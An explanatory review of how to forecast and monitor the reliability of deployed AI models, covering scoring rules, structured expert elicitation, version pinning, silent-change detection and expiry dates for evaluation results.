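A forecaster's Brier score can get worse after an update even if she has kept up with the change, because the score depends partly on how predictable the outcomes are. The second term in the earlier formula, p(1 − p), remains even when she knows the true probability. It is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%.

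Take again the model that is right 97% of the time before an update and 83% afterwards. One user states the true rate in both periods, and another says 90% throughout. Their average Brier scores would be:

| | Before the update (97% right) | After the update (83% right) |
|---|---|---|
| States the true rate | 0.029 | 0.141 |
| Says 90% throughout | 0.034 | 0.146 |

The first user adjusts perfectly to the update, but her score still becomes almost five times as bad. The second user's score before the update is far better than the first user's score afterwards, although he never learned anything. Within each period, his score is worse than hers by 0.005, the square of his 7-point error. The logarithmic score has the same problem, since its penalty for stating the true rate rises from 0.13 to 0.46 after the update.

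How far ahead people forecast matters for the same reason. If a model has a 5% chance of degrading each month, someone who knows this gets an average Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.05 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.25 for forecasts a year ahead. An employer who ranked staff by raw scores would favour those who made short-term forecasts about stable systems.

Dividing each score by the score of someone who always states the period's true rate doesn't fully solve this. By that measure, the user who says 90% throughout does 17% worse than that person before the update and 3% worse after it, although his estimate is off by 7 percentage points both times. Comparing people who answered the same questions over the same period is safer, because the unavoidable part of the score is the same for everyone.

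## Whether structured expert elicitation improves forecasts

*Structured elicitation* is a fixed procedure for obtaining, discussing and combining several experts' numerical judgements. Engineers use it to predict failures of equipment for which they have little data, and a team that has used a rented model for two months has similarly little data. In tests so far, much of the benefit has come from the simplest step, averaging several private estimates. The evidence for discussing the estimates, and for giving some experts more weight than others, is weaker.

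### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

*Improving expert forecasts in reliability. Application and evidence for structured elicitation protocols* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) recommends the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) for groups as small as five to nine people with varied backgrounds.

Suppose the support team wants to know how many months a new version of its model will last before its error rate crosses 5%. Each member of the group studies the question and privately gives her lowest and highest plausible figures and her best estimate. She also states how confident she is, from 50% to 100%, that the true figure lies between her lowest and highest.

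Because people choose different confidence levels, the organisers rescale every range to the same one. If a member's best estimate is 6 months and she is 60% confident in a range of 4 to 10, the organisers multiply the distance on each side of her best estimate by 90/60, which gives a 90% range of 3 to 12 months. This method is crude, because if her uncertainty followed a bell curve, her 90% range would be almost twice as wide as her 60% range, not one and a half times. But people are less overconfident when they choose the confidence level themselves than when asked for a 90% range, and members can correct the rescaled figures later.

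A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates. Members discuss their reasons and evidence, and check that they all understood the question the same way. Each member gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average the second estimates.

Unlike the original form of *Delphi*, IDEA doesn't require members to agree. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds, but don't talk to each other directly. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) points out that Delphi answers can converge without becoming more accurate. Experts seem to benefit more when they see each other's reasons as well as the numbers.

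### Weighting experts by their record

Averaging gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's *Classical Model* gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which she should think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

Suppose Farah, George and Hana answer ten seed questions about how long earlier AI tools stayed within their error limits. The table shows where the true answers fell:

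| Expert | Below the low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| George | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Hana | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |

Over many questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers in the four columns. The calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would get results at least as far from those shares as the ones observed. To calculate it, the organisers multiply each observed share by the logarithm of its ratio to the ideal share, and add the results. For Farah this gives

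2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044.

They multiply this by twice the number of questions to get 0.89, then look that up in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly about 83% of the time.

The three experts now forecast how many months the new version of the support model will last:

| Expert | Low | Middle | High | Information score | Calibration × information | Weight |
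|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 86% |
| George | 9 | 10 | 12 | 1.61 | 0.02 | 6% |
| Hana | 2 | 9 | 22 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 8% |

The information score measures how much an expert's forecast differs from treating every moment between 0 and 24 months as equally likely. The method gets this range by taking the group's figures, which run from 2 to 22 months, and extending their span by a tenth at each end. Hana's low and high figures cover most of the 24 months, so her forecast provides little information. George's forecast is by far the most precise, but he gets the least weight because his ranges contained only five of the ten seed answers.

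If each expert's probability is spread evenly between the figures she gave, weighting the three forecasts equally gives a 33% chance that the model degrades within eight months, while using the performance weights gives 47%. The support team might well choose a different date for its next check depending on which figure it used.

The organisers also have to decide what to average. Averaging the three low figures and the three high figures separately gives a range of 5 to 17 months. Averaging the experts' probabilities for every possible date gives a 90% range of about 3 to 20 months, which is wider because it includes their disagreement in the uncertainty.

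The weights above use each expert's information score on the question being forecast. Another version uses her average information score over the seed questions, so her weight is the same for every forecast. Organisers can also exclude experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

### Forecasting aircraft losses

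Hemming and colleagues ran the closest test found, combining both methods in a 2017 exercise for the Australian Department of Defence. The department was considering buying an aircraft, referred to as the Skua, that Australian forces had never flown. It had some data on losses from a foreign air force that already used the aircraft, but needed experts to adjust the data for Australian conditions.

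The 17 main questions all had the same form: if a foreign fleet lost a given number of Skuas over its lifetime because of, say, inexperienced crews, how many would an Australian fleet of the same size lose for that reason? The experts also answered 15 seed questions about human error, engineering and weather. All but two of these concerned past events, because the organisers had no suitable new data. The organisers later dropped one seed question that duplicated another.

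Of the 113 people invited, 23 agreed to take part and 20 finished. They had two and a half weeks to answer by email, then attended a two-day workshop to discuss the questions and revise their estimates. Hemming and colleagues scored only nine participants, because the other eleven had looked up or already knew the answer to at least one seed question. Some had followed links in the questionnaire, thinking they were background reading.

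These are the results for the nine experts on the 14 remaining seed questions, with the detailed scores that Hemming and colleagues published alongside the study:

| Forecast | Answers inside the 90% range | Width of the range | Error of the best estimate | Calibration × information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, before discussion | 5 of 14 | 31% | 0.10 | 0.00004 |
| Median expert, after | 8 of 14 | 28% | 0.07 | 0.009 |
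| Equal weights, before | 13 of 14 | 67% | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Equal weights, after | 13 of 14 | 63% | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Performance weights, same for all questions, before | 13 of 14 | 59% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Performance weights, same for all questions, after | 13 of 14 | 65% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Performance weights, set for each question, before | 13 of 14 | 51% | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Performance weights, set for each question, after | 13 of 14 | 52% | 0.06 | 0.64 |

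(The width is a share of the span between the lowest and highest figures that anyone gave. The error can run from 0 to about 0.3, and lower is better. In the last column, higher is better.)

Individual experts were badly overconfident. A calibrated expert's 90% ranges would contain about 13 of the 14 answers, but the median expert's contained 5 before the discussion and 8 after it. Among the eight experts who reported their experience, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise was related to performance overall.

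Averaging the experts' probabilities corrected their overconfidence before any discussion, mainly by widening the ranges. The experts were confident about different figures, so the average covered most of what any of them thought possible. The group's ranges may even have been too wide, since they contained all 13 of the seed answers they could have contained. The way the organisers adjusted the figures guaranteed that the 14th answer would fall above everyone's range.

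The effect of the discussion is harder to assess. Afterwards, eight of the nine experts gave ranges that contained more of the correct answers, and seven gave more accurate best estimates. But Hemming and colleagues changed the form of some questions between the two rounds, because questions asking for ratios had confused the experts, and that change alone could have improved the estimates. Some people at the workshops had already seen some of the seed answers, although the facilitators asked them to stay quiet when the group discussed those questions. No control group revised its estimates without a discussion, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions twice.

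The advantage of performance weights is even less certain, because Hemming and colleagues tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. Before the discussion, the weighted forecasts had a calibration score of 0.66, compared with 0.53 for equal weights. That gap comes entirely from one true answer falling just above the middle figure instead of below it. After the discussion, equal weights scored 0.66, and performance weights that were the same for all questions scored 0.53. The weighted forecasts had narrower ranges in most cases, which is useful if they are equally reliable.

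The weights were also unstable. When each expert had one weight for all questions, the best expert got 74% of the total before the discussion and 17% after. Another expert's share rose from 14% to 49%. Both sets of weights came from the same people answering the same 14 questions a few weeks apart.

No one has checked the forecasts of aircraft losses against outcomes, and Hemming and colleagues say the answers cannot be obtained. The ranges became much narrower after the discussion, but that isn't evidence that they became more accurate. Many experts had answered in whole aircraft with modest confidence, and rescaling their answers to 90% confidence made the original ranges very wide. The discussion was useful in practice because it produced a list of more than 200 factors that could raise or lower losses. It also showed that experts had understood one question in two equally reasonable ways,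 so the organisers split it.

The study is closer to the problem of AI reliability than the experiments with ships or dots, because the experts had to predict failures over years of use. But they predicted how many aircraft would be lost, not when the loss rate would cross a limit. Aircraft also change slowly, because an air force usually modifies only a few at a time, and engineers can inspect the changes. An AI provider can replace the model for every customer overnight without saying what is different, so one bad update can affect them all. The foreign air force's record stays relevant as long as both countries fly much the same aircraft, but another customer's record with an AI model may come from a version that no longer exists.

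The support team could still ask a question in the same form. If updates push the error rate over the limit for 20 out of 100 other customers, for how many out of 100 teams like this one would updates do the same? To answer, people would have to think about how their own use differs from that of the other customers. This would work only if somebody had collected the other customers' results.

### Forecasts about a reef and about politics

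Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA by asking participants to predict 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. Participants made their forecasts in March and early April 2016, and the results came in between May and October. In the first round, 76 people took part in eight randomly chosen groups, and 58 of them stayed for the second round after discussing the questions by email.

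The typical group's best estimates had errors about a quarter smaller than the typical individual's, both before and after the discussion. Averaging did not improve calibration this time, as the 80% ranges of the median group and the median individual both contained 9 of the 13 scorable answers before the discussion. The organisers averaged the ends of the ranges instead of the probabilities, which is probably why the groups' ranges were no wider than the individuals' and calibration did not improve. After the discussion, the median group's ranges contained 10 of 13, or 77%, close to the ideal 80%.

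After the discussion, the median participant who revised any best estimates changed only three, and about two-thirds of the revisions brought the estimate closer to the truth. Some of the largest corrections came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had predicted 60 starfish in each two-minute survey, then looked at the data again and lowered the figure to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Like the aircraft study, this study had no control group to show how much people would have improved by simply thinking again.

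The combined forecast of all 58 people was no more accurate than those of the groups of five to nine. Experience and self-rated expertise again did not predict who would be accurate. A company may therefore get a better forecast about its AI system by asking six employees from different departments than by looking for its leading expert, and asking sixty would probably not improve the forecast further.

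The reef study was meant to score 14 questions, but one, about stranded turtles, had to be dropped because the method of collecting the data changed during the survey. Forecasts about AI systems can have the same problem. If the support team starts marking answers more strictly halfway through a six-month forecast, it won't know whether a drop in scores came from the model or the marking.

Hanea and colleagues used IDEA in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Over four years, 150 participants answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Turkey would release a Kurdish rebel leader by a certain date. Nobody answered more than 96 of the 155 questions. Most questions had an answer within a year, so the researchers could calculate Brier scores for forecasts made before and after discussion.

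Most participants who changed their forecasts moved them toward what actually happened. Those who posted more comments and shared more sources also had better scores. Hanea and colleagues take this as support for discussion, but people who know more about politics may both comment more and forecast better. Participants also became more confident after the discussion, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Among those who had answered at least 20 questions, people with narrower ranges did not reliably have better Brier scores.

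The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, also used structured discussion and found that it helped. Training is often recommended too, usually with practice questions and feedback. But Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, conclude that nobody has rigorously measured how much training improves experts' judgements in structured protocols. The formal studies they cite on training and feedback used undergraduates. They also know of no well-powered experiment that compares IDEA, the Classical Model and SHELF, a third method in which the experts try to agree on a single forecast. An organisation therefore has to choose among the three largely on cost and convenience.

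### Whether good forecasters stay good

Performance weights are useful only if the people who did well on the seed questions also do well on the questions that matter. The tournament allowed a direct test of this because, from the third year, the researchers put the previous year's best forecasters into one group without telling them. That group did better than the others each year, but in the year for which Hanea and colleagues give detailed results, the difference was small enough to be chance. Applying the Classical Model's weights within the group improved the forecasts slightly further, but that gain could also be chance.

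Researchers can't run such a test on most professional elicitations, because the answers to the main questions arrive decades later or never. Instead, they use *cross-validation*, which means setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing the combined forecast on the rest. Hanea and colleagues report that performance weights beat equal weights in 54 of 73 professional studies tested this way. If the two methods were equally good and the studies were independent, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 times.

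Weighting experts could also help a lot, because many are poor at stating their uncertainty. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the experts had acceptable calibration scores in 33 applications of the Classical Model between 2006 and early 2015. A group with one good forecaster and several overconfident ones can improve its forecasts a lot by identifying the good one.

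The count of 54 out of 73 doesn't show how much better the weighted forecasts were. More basically, Bolger and Rowe, whose argument Hanea and colleagues discuss, doubt that researchers can measure stable differences between experts well enough to set weights. The shift from 74% to 17% in the aircraft study gives this doubt some support. Cross-validation also tests experts only on other seed questions, which the same organisers wrote at the same time and often about the same kind of past event. An expert could do well on all of them and still be poor at predicting something new.

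Hanea and colleagues defend the method by arguing that starting from some data is better than starting from none. This is reasonable when the seed questions closely resemble the main ones. In a later review, they call this resemblance paramount but say little is known about what makes a good seed question. They also recommend asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the main questions, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another.

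Good seed questions about AI reliability would be hard to find. The support team could ask its experts whether the model's next 100 answers will include more than five mistakes and know the result within two weeks, but this would test their knowledge of the current error rate, not their ability to predict how long it will last. Testing that ability would require at least ten cases in which someone had recorded how long an AI system stayed within its limit, with results the experts didn't already know. Without such cases, weighting the experts equally is safer because it requires no seed questions.

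### Forecasts about the best AI models

Experts make numerical forecasts about AI, and some can already be compared with results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records).

One question was about METR's 80% time horizon, the counterpart of its 50% horizon for tasks at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. The longest horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Panellists predicted the longest one that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and also when a model would first reach 8 hours:

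| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the horizon had risen by most of the amount that the median expert expected in more than eight months. Unless METR revises the figure downwards, the public's median forecast is already too low. The medians for experts and superforecasters could still be right, but only if the record rises by less than half an hour over the rest of the year.

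This is weak evidence about the panel's skill because it concerns a single question. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median will be too low half the time. The record also jumps when a developer releases a new model, so misjudging one release date can make a sensible forecast look poor for several months. Some panellists may have answered after METR published the new result, which would have made the question easier for them.

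The experts' two medians also imply a sharp slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means a doubling about every seven months, while growth from 3.4 to 8 hours by 2030 means a doubling about every two and a half to three years. There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, and medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly. But a facilitator in an IDEA workshop could have shown the experts this pattern and asked whether they meant it.

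Most of the survey's other forecasts can't be scored yet. For example, the panel estimated how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 means "technology of the century". Superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. Nobody will know for years whether these changes made the forecasts more accurate.

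The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of the panel's own members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defining it as an affordable system that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. The experts' median forecast was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. The eventual answer will depend on the panellists' opinions as well as on what AI systems can do.

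None of these questions is about how long a particular system will stay reliable. The record for the longest time horizon can rise while an older model that a company depends on gets worse. If rapid progress leads the provider to replace the model more often, the support team's knowledge of it might be useful for less time.

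## What updates do to scores, expert weights and forecasts

Scoring rules and expert weights depend on a record of past results. After an update, that record may describe a system that no longer exists, so these methods could fail when people need them. This is a serious problem for forecasts of how long a system will stay reliable, but a smaller one for estimates of its current error rate.

### How long a score takes to expose an old belief

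Suppose a model used to be right 95% of the time, and an update has cut this to 80%. Ines hasn't noticed and still gives every answer a 95% chance of being right. Jonas has noticed and says 80%. When an answer is right, Ines's Brier score is better than his by 0.0375 (0.0025 against 0.04). When it is wrong, hers is worse by 0.2625 (0.9025 against 0.64). On average, she does worse by

0.2 × 0.2625 − 0.8 × 0.0375 = 0.0225,

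which is the square of her 15-point error.

This gap is hard to detect because the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.12, more than five times its average. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, showing that Jonas forecasts better takes about 180 answers, from (2.487 × 0.12/0.0225)². If the update had cut reliability only to 90%, it would take about 890.

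Comparing scores is a slow way to find the problem, though. Ines's forecast implies one error in 20 answers. A colleague who counts errors and raises the alarm at four or more in 27 answers has a 4% risk of a false alarm and an 82% chance of catching the drop. The scores take longer because Ines's forecast still scores better than Jonas's if the true rate is above 87.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Comparing scores therefore requires enough answers to establish that the rate is below 87.5%, while counting errors requires only enough to establish that it is below 95%.

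At 50 checks a week, the support team would have 180 results in under four weeks. Most versions last longer than that, judging by the dates that Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, collected for a handful of models:

| Version | Time from release to withdrawal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 version | 21 months (shutdown set for January 2027) |
| Mistral Large, November 2024 version | 18 months |
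| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, through the host Together AI | 9 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 weeks |

Forecasting whether the model will stay within its error limit next month produces only one result a month. Collecting 180 results from one system would take 15 years, and even 27 would take longer than any of these versions lasted. A team that keeps checking answers can therefore use scores to correct its estimate of the current error rate in time to be useful, but one system's scores come too late to correct the team's forecasts of how long the system will stay reliable.

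### How much of the old record to keep

After an update, a team can estimate reliability from a long record, which is partly out of date, or from a short one, which is noisy. Suppose the model was right 95% of the time until an update 50 checks ago. The table shows the typical error of the team's estimate, in percentage points:

| Latest checks used | Update changed nothing | Reliability fell to 92% | Reliability fell to 80% |
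|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 13.2 |

The team should discard all results from before the update if the drop was large, but keep them if it was small. After a small drop, the noise in 50 new checks causes more error than the old results do. However, the team has to choose before it knows how large the drop was.

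The same trade-off applies to expert weights, but there is far less data. Suppose the seed questions are about how long earlier versions from one provider lasted, and the provider releases a version every six months. Ten questions cover five years, and keeping only the last two years leaves four questions. An overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time has a 5% chance of getting at least eight of ten questions right, but a 31% chance of getting at least three of four. A shorter record would often give her too much weight.

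A longer record doesn't solve the problem either, because it can support more than one conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that emeralds are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, an expert with ten good forecasts may understand how AI tools fail, or may just have learned one provider's release schedule. Finding out which would take questions about another provider or a later period, rather than more questions from the same years. Reynolds argues that evidence has to match a claim in period as well as in system, population, conditions and outcome.

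Some findings still hold after a model is updated. In 248,400 requests over 13 months, Facchini had models from five providers decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. Founders from elite universities got more money in all sixteen runs on the main pitch, but the size of the advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. The advantage could also shift between how often founders were funded and how much they got. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders slightly more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor funded elite founders more often by 33 percentage points, but the gap in amounts shrank to about €9,000.

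An expert who predicted only the direction of this bias would have been right about every version, but one who predicted its size or form would not have been. The audit measured bias rather than accuracy, but it suggests that expert weights based on old versions are more useful for broad questions than for precise ones.

### Calibration without foresight

A forecaster whose record is perfectly calibrated over many updates may still be unable to predict the next one. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, 1998) proved that a randomised strategy can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. Foster and Hart later used this kind of strategy in their objection to calibration.

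The forecaster has to randomise because an opponent who knew her forecasts in advance could always make her wrong. He would prevent the event whenever she said 50% or more, and cause it whenever she said less. Randomising can protect her if he knows only her method, not her next forecast.

In one simple version of the strategy, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a record for each. Suppose the events she gave 60% have happened a little too often, and those she gave 70% a little too rarely. (She can always find such a neighbouring pair, or a figure with a perfect record, because events she gives 0% can't happen too rarely and events she gives 100% can't happen too often.) She tosses a weighted coin to choose between 60% and 70%. If the event happens, the record for 60% gets worse if she chose 60%, and the record for 70% improves if she chose 70%. If it doesn't happen, the effects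 are reversed. With the right weights, the expected gains and losses nearly cancel whether or not the event happens, so her average error shrinks as the forecasts accumulate.

If an update makes the model worse, this forecaster will lower her forecasts only after the errors appear. Despite the theorem, a team could test for foresight by checking whether a forecaster lowers her estimates more before harmful updates than before harmless ones, and whether she beats someone who always states the recent average. The theorem also concerns the long run, so nobody could use this trick to earn a high weight from ten seed questions.

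### Splitting the forecast

A forecaster can keep more of her record useful by estimating the chance of an update separately from what happens with and without one. Suppose the support team expects at most one update in the next three months and puts its chance at 30%. (The average rate of change that Chauvin and colleagues measured would give about 19%.) Without an update, the model stays 95% reliable. One update in three cuts reliability to 80%, and the others leave it unchanged, so the expected reliability after an update is 90%. The reliability to expect in three months is

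0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% = 93.5%.

The chance that the model is still within a 10% error limit is a different figure, 1 − 0.3 × ⅓, or 90%.

If the provider then announces an update, the team replaces the 30% with 100%. The expected reliability becomes 90%, and the chance of staying within the limit becomes 67%. The team doesn't have to revise its other estimates.

The team can also test each part of the forecast against different evidence. Every monitored model provides a result on whether an update arrives within three months, so forecasts of updates can build up a record quickly. Ordinary checks show how reliable the model is between updates. The estimate of what share of updates do harm is the weakest part, because one customer sees so few updates. This makes the split forecast least certain when an update is about to arrive. If the share could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the chance of staying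 within the limit is between 82% and 97% before an update is announced, but between 40% and 90% afterwards.

The example also assumes that nothing else changes, including the mix of questions customers ask.

### What a fixed version leaves open

A team can reduce the chance of an update by *pinning*, which means requesting a fixed version instead of an alias. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats not pinning as a defect in a program, since the program's behaviour can change without anyone editing it.

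People who pin a model version assume that the same name will keep giving the same behaviour. Facchini tested this with the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. It was the only one of four models from the 2025 audit still available under its old name a year later. The prompts were identical, but the overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005). The advantage for elite founders fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and was 0.38 in a repeat five weeks later.

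This is moderate evidence that the behaviour changed. No single difference passed the strictest test, the 2025 logs don't record which model answered, and one repeat is too few to show how much results normally vary. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar case with a pinned Claude model, in which one component of a bias halved while a related one stayed the same. A single overall score might have missed that change.

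A pinned model can also give different answers when nothing has changed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used two successive versions of Claude Sonnet to judge other models' answers. When each version judged the same items again, one changed its verdict on 5.2% of them and the other on 3.6%. A team that expects identical answers from a pinned model will mistake some of this noise for an update.

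Providers' documents show that some things can still change after a user pins a model version. Facchini found that Anthropic's promise to keep fixed versions unchanged excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can affect outputs. None of the six companies' standard contracts guarantees a stable model, though contracts for large customers may differ.

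Pinning also ends when the provider retires the version. The notice periods in the companies' documents range from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the stated period with the actual notice, customers got three months instead of six. Three months is still enough for the support team to test a replacement.

### Testing new versions and watching for silent changes

A *regression test* checks whether a new version still does what the old one did. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that a company write down what its application needs, group its tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause, and block any version that falls below the required pass rate in any group. Separate groups matter because an overall score can hide new errors of the kind that Bansal and colleagues studied.

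Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins was fairly stable, but tasks that required a strict data format varied more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and several returned empty results. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suggest that the model had changed without notice, but some identical prompts passed on one run and failed on another, so chance could explain the difference.

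The required pass rates were chosen by intuition, and a small test makes any threshold unreliable. Suppose a company requires each version to pass at least 19 of 20 test cases. It would reject a version with a true pass rate of 97% about 12% of the time, and accept one with a true pass rate of 85% about 18% of the time. Even a much larger test covers only the problems its designers thought of. It also can't block a change that the provider makes without notice, or keep an old version available after its retirement date.

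The team needs a monitor to detect silent changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes one that finds prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, because a tiny change inside the model can then change which word it picks. The method sends random short prompts three times each, at the setting that makes the model's output least random, and keeps those that produce different answers. It later resends the prompts it kept and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents a year per endpoint.

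In 23 days, the monitor found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one. The monitor can often detect when a developer has trained a model on just one more example, so it will also flag many changes that make no difference to customers.

Like the log-probability monitor, this monitor can't show whether the model got worse, but the team can use it to decide when to start a new record. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) similarly notes that safety tests may no longer apply after a silent change. In the earlier example, a team that knew the update had happened 50 checks ago could at least choose between the old and new records.

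### Ranges that widen after a miss

*Conformal inference* puts a range around a forecast. If the support team forecasts how many wrong answers it will find each week, it can measure how far its past forecasts missed and make the range wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of those misses. This assumes that next week will resemble the weeks in the record, and an update can make that assumption false.

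*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, 2021) drops that assumption by adjusting the range after every result. The method starts with a working miss rate of 10%. With one choice of step size, each miss lowers this rate by 4.5 points, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.5 points. Nine hits offset one miss, so the actual share of misses settles near 10% however the system changes.

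As with Foster and Vohra's forecaster, the guarantee covers only the long run. With this step size, the share of misses over T forecasts can differ from 10% by up to 19/T. After a year of weekly forecasts, the share could be as high as about 47%, and it takes almost 1,000 forecasts to guarantee a share within 2 percentage points of 10%. A larger step tightens the guarantee but makes the ranges more erratic.

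The method can also meet its target with useless ranges. Three misses in a row take the working rate from 10% to below zero, and the next range is then unlimited, so it is certain to contain the answer.

This is still a reasonable way to recover from an unnoticed update when forecasting weekly error counts. But it adjusts only after forecasts miss and needs regular results, so it helps little in forecasting how long a version will last.

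### Expiry dates for evaluations

Another response is to put an expiry date on test results. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score should come with a statement of how strong the evidence is, what it applies to and how long it is valid. They suggest weeks for ratings by crowd workers, months for a controlled study with human judges, and no time limit for a mathematical proof. Once a result expired, users would treat it as uncertain rather than wrong.

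These periods depend on the quality of the evidence rather than on how fast the system changes. If a provider replaces a model, careful and hasty studies of the old version become outdated on the same day. Companies could also rerun a weak test just to renew its date. Gilda and Gilda reply that renewal wouldn't raise their limit on trust in weak evidence, but the rerun test would still be no more informative.

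Other proposals tie expiry to changes. *R-BED* (2026) describes a register in which each test result lists the parts of the system it depends on, a review date and the changes that would invalidate it. Depending on what changed, the company might only record the change, ask a person to confirm the result, or run the test again. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) likewise proposes that companies state which changes invalidate a claim and how much they must then retest. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) instead describes evidence as weakening along a different curve for each system until it falls below a threshold, but someone would have to measure those curves before a company could use them to set a date.

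Facchini also favours repeating an audit when the model changes rather than at fixed intervals. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, but within a year of the 2025 audit, three of the four models were no longer available in the way the audit had used them, and the fourth showed a different pattern of bias. However, a rule based on model changes fails when nobody notices the change, and a gradual shift in customers' questions wouldn't trigger a new audit. Setting a review date as well can help in both cases.

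Published research on AI also ages quickly. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and measured the age of the newest model each had tested:

| Type of publication | Number | Median age of the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprint | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
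| All | 40 | 281 days |

In 35 of the 40 papers, at least one of the model families tested already had a newer member by the time the paper appeared. Only seven papers identified a model precisely enough to show which version they had used, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Recent papers did not always use recent models, since three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had used models between 455 and 722 days old.

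Iacono chose the studies for variety and coded them alone, so the figures don't describe AI research in general. They also measure the age of the models, not whether the findings had become false. Despite its title, the audit doesn't estimate a half-life. Iacono suggests that claims about what current models can do need frequent updating, while findings about how people learn or work with AI may last longer. He describes this as a proposal, not a tested schedule.

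The suggested periods have very different foundations:

| Period | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one year for a bias audit | New York City | Set by rule, and Facchini's results count against it |
| Weeks, months or no limit, by type of evidence | Gilda and Gilda | Stipulated; they leave the measurement of decay to future work |
| Six to twelve months for a fixed set of test questions | Earlier research cited by Gilda and Gilda | Data on questions leaking into training material, not on deployed systems |
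| Weeks for a result that depends on one model | Liu | One case, which a fault at an intermediary could explain |
| One year until the review of the 40-study audit | Iacono | Stipulated, with earlier review if important new evidence appears |

A team could instead calculate how long to wait between tests from its own risk of harmful changes. If harmful changes have a 5% chance of occurring each month, and the team accepts a 10% risk that its results are out of date, it should test again after about two months, because the chance of no harmful change in that time is 0.95², or about 0.90. At 1% a month it could wait ten months, and at 10% only one. The accuracy of this calculation depends on how well the team estimates the rate of harmful changes.
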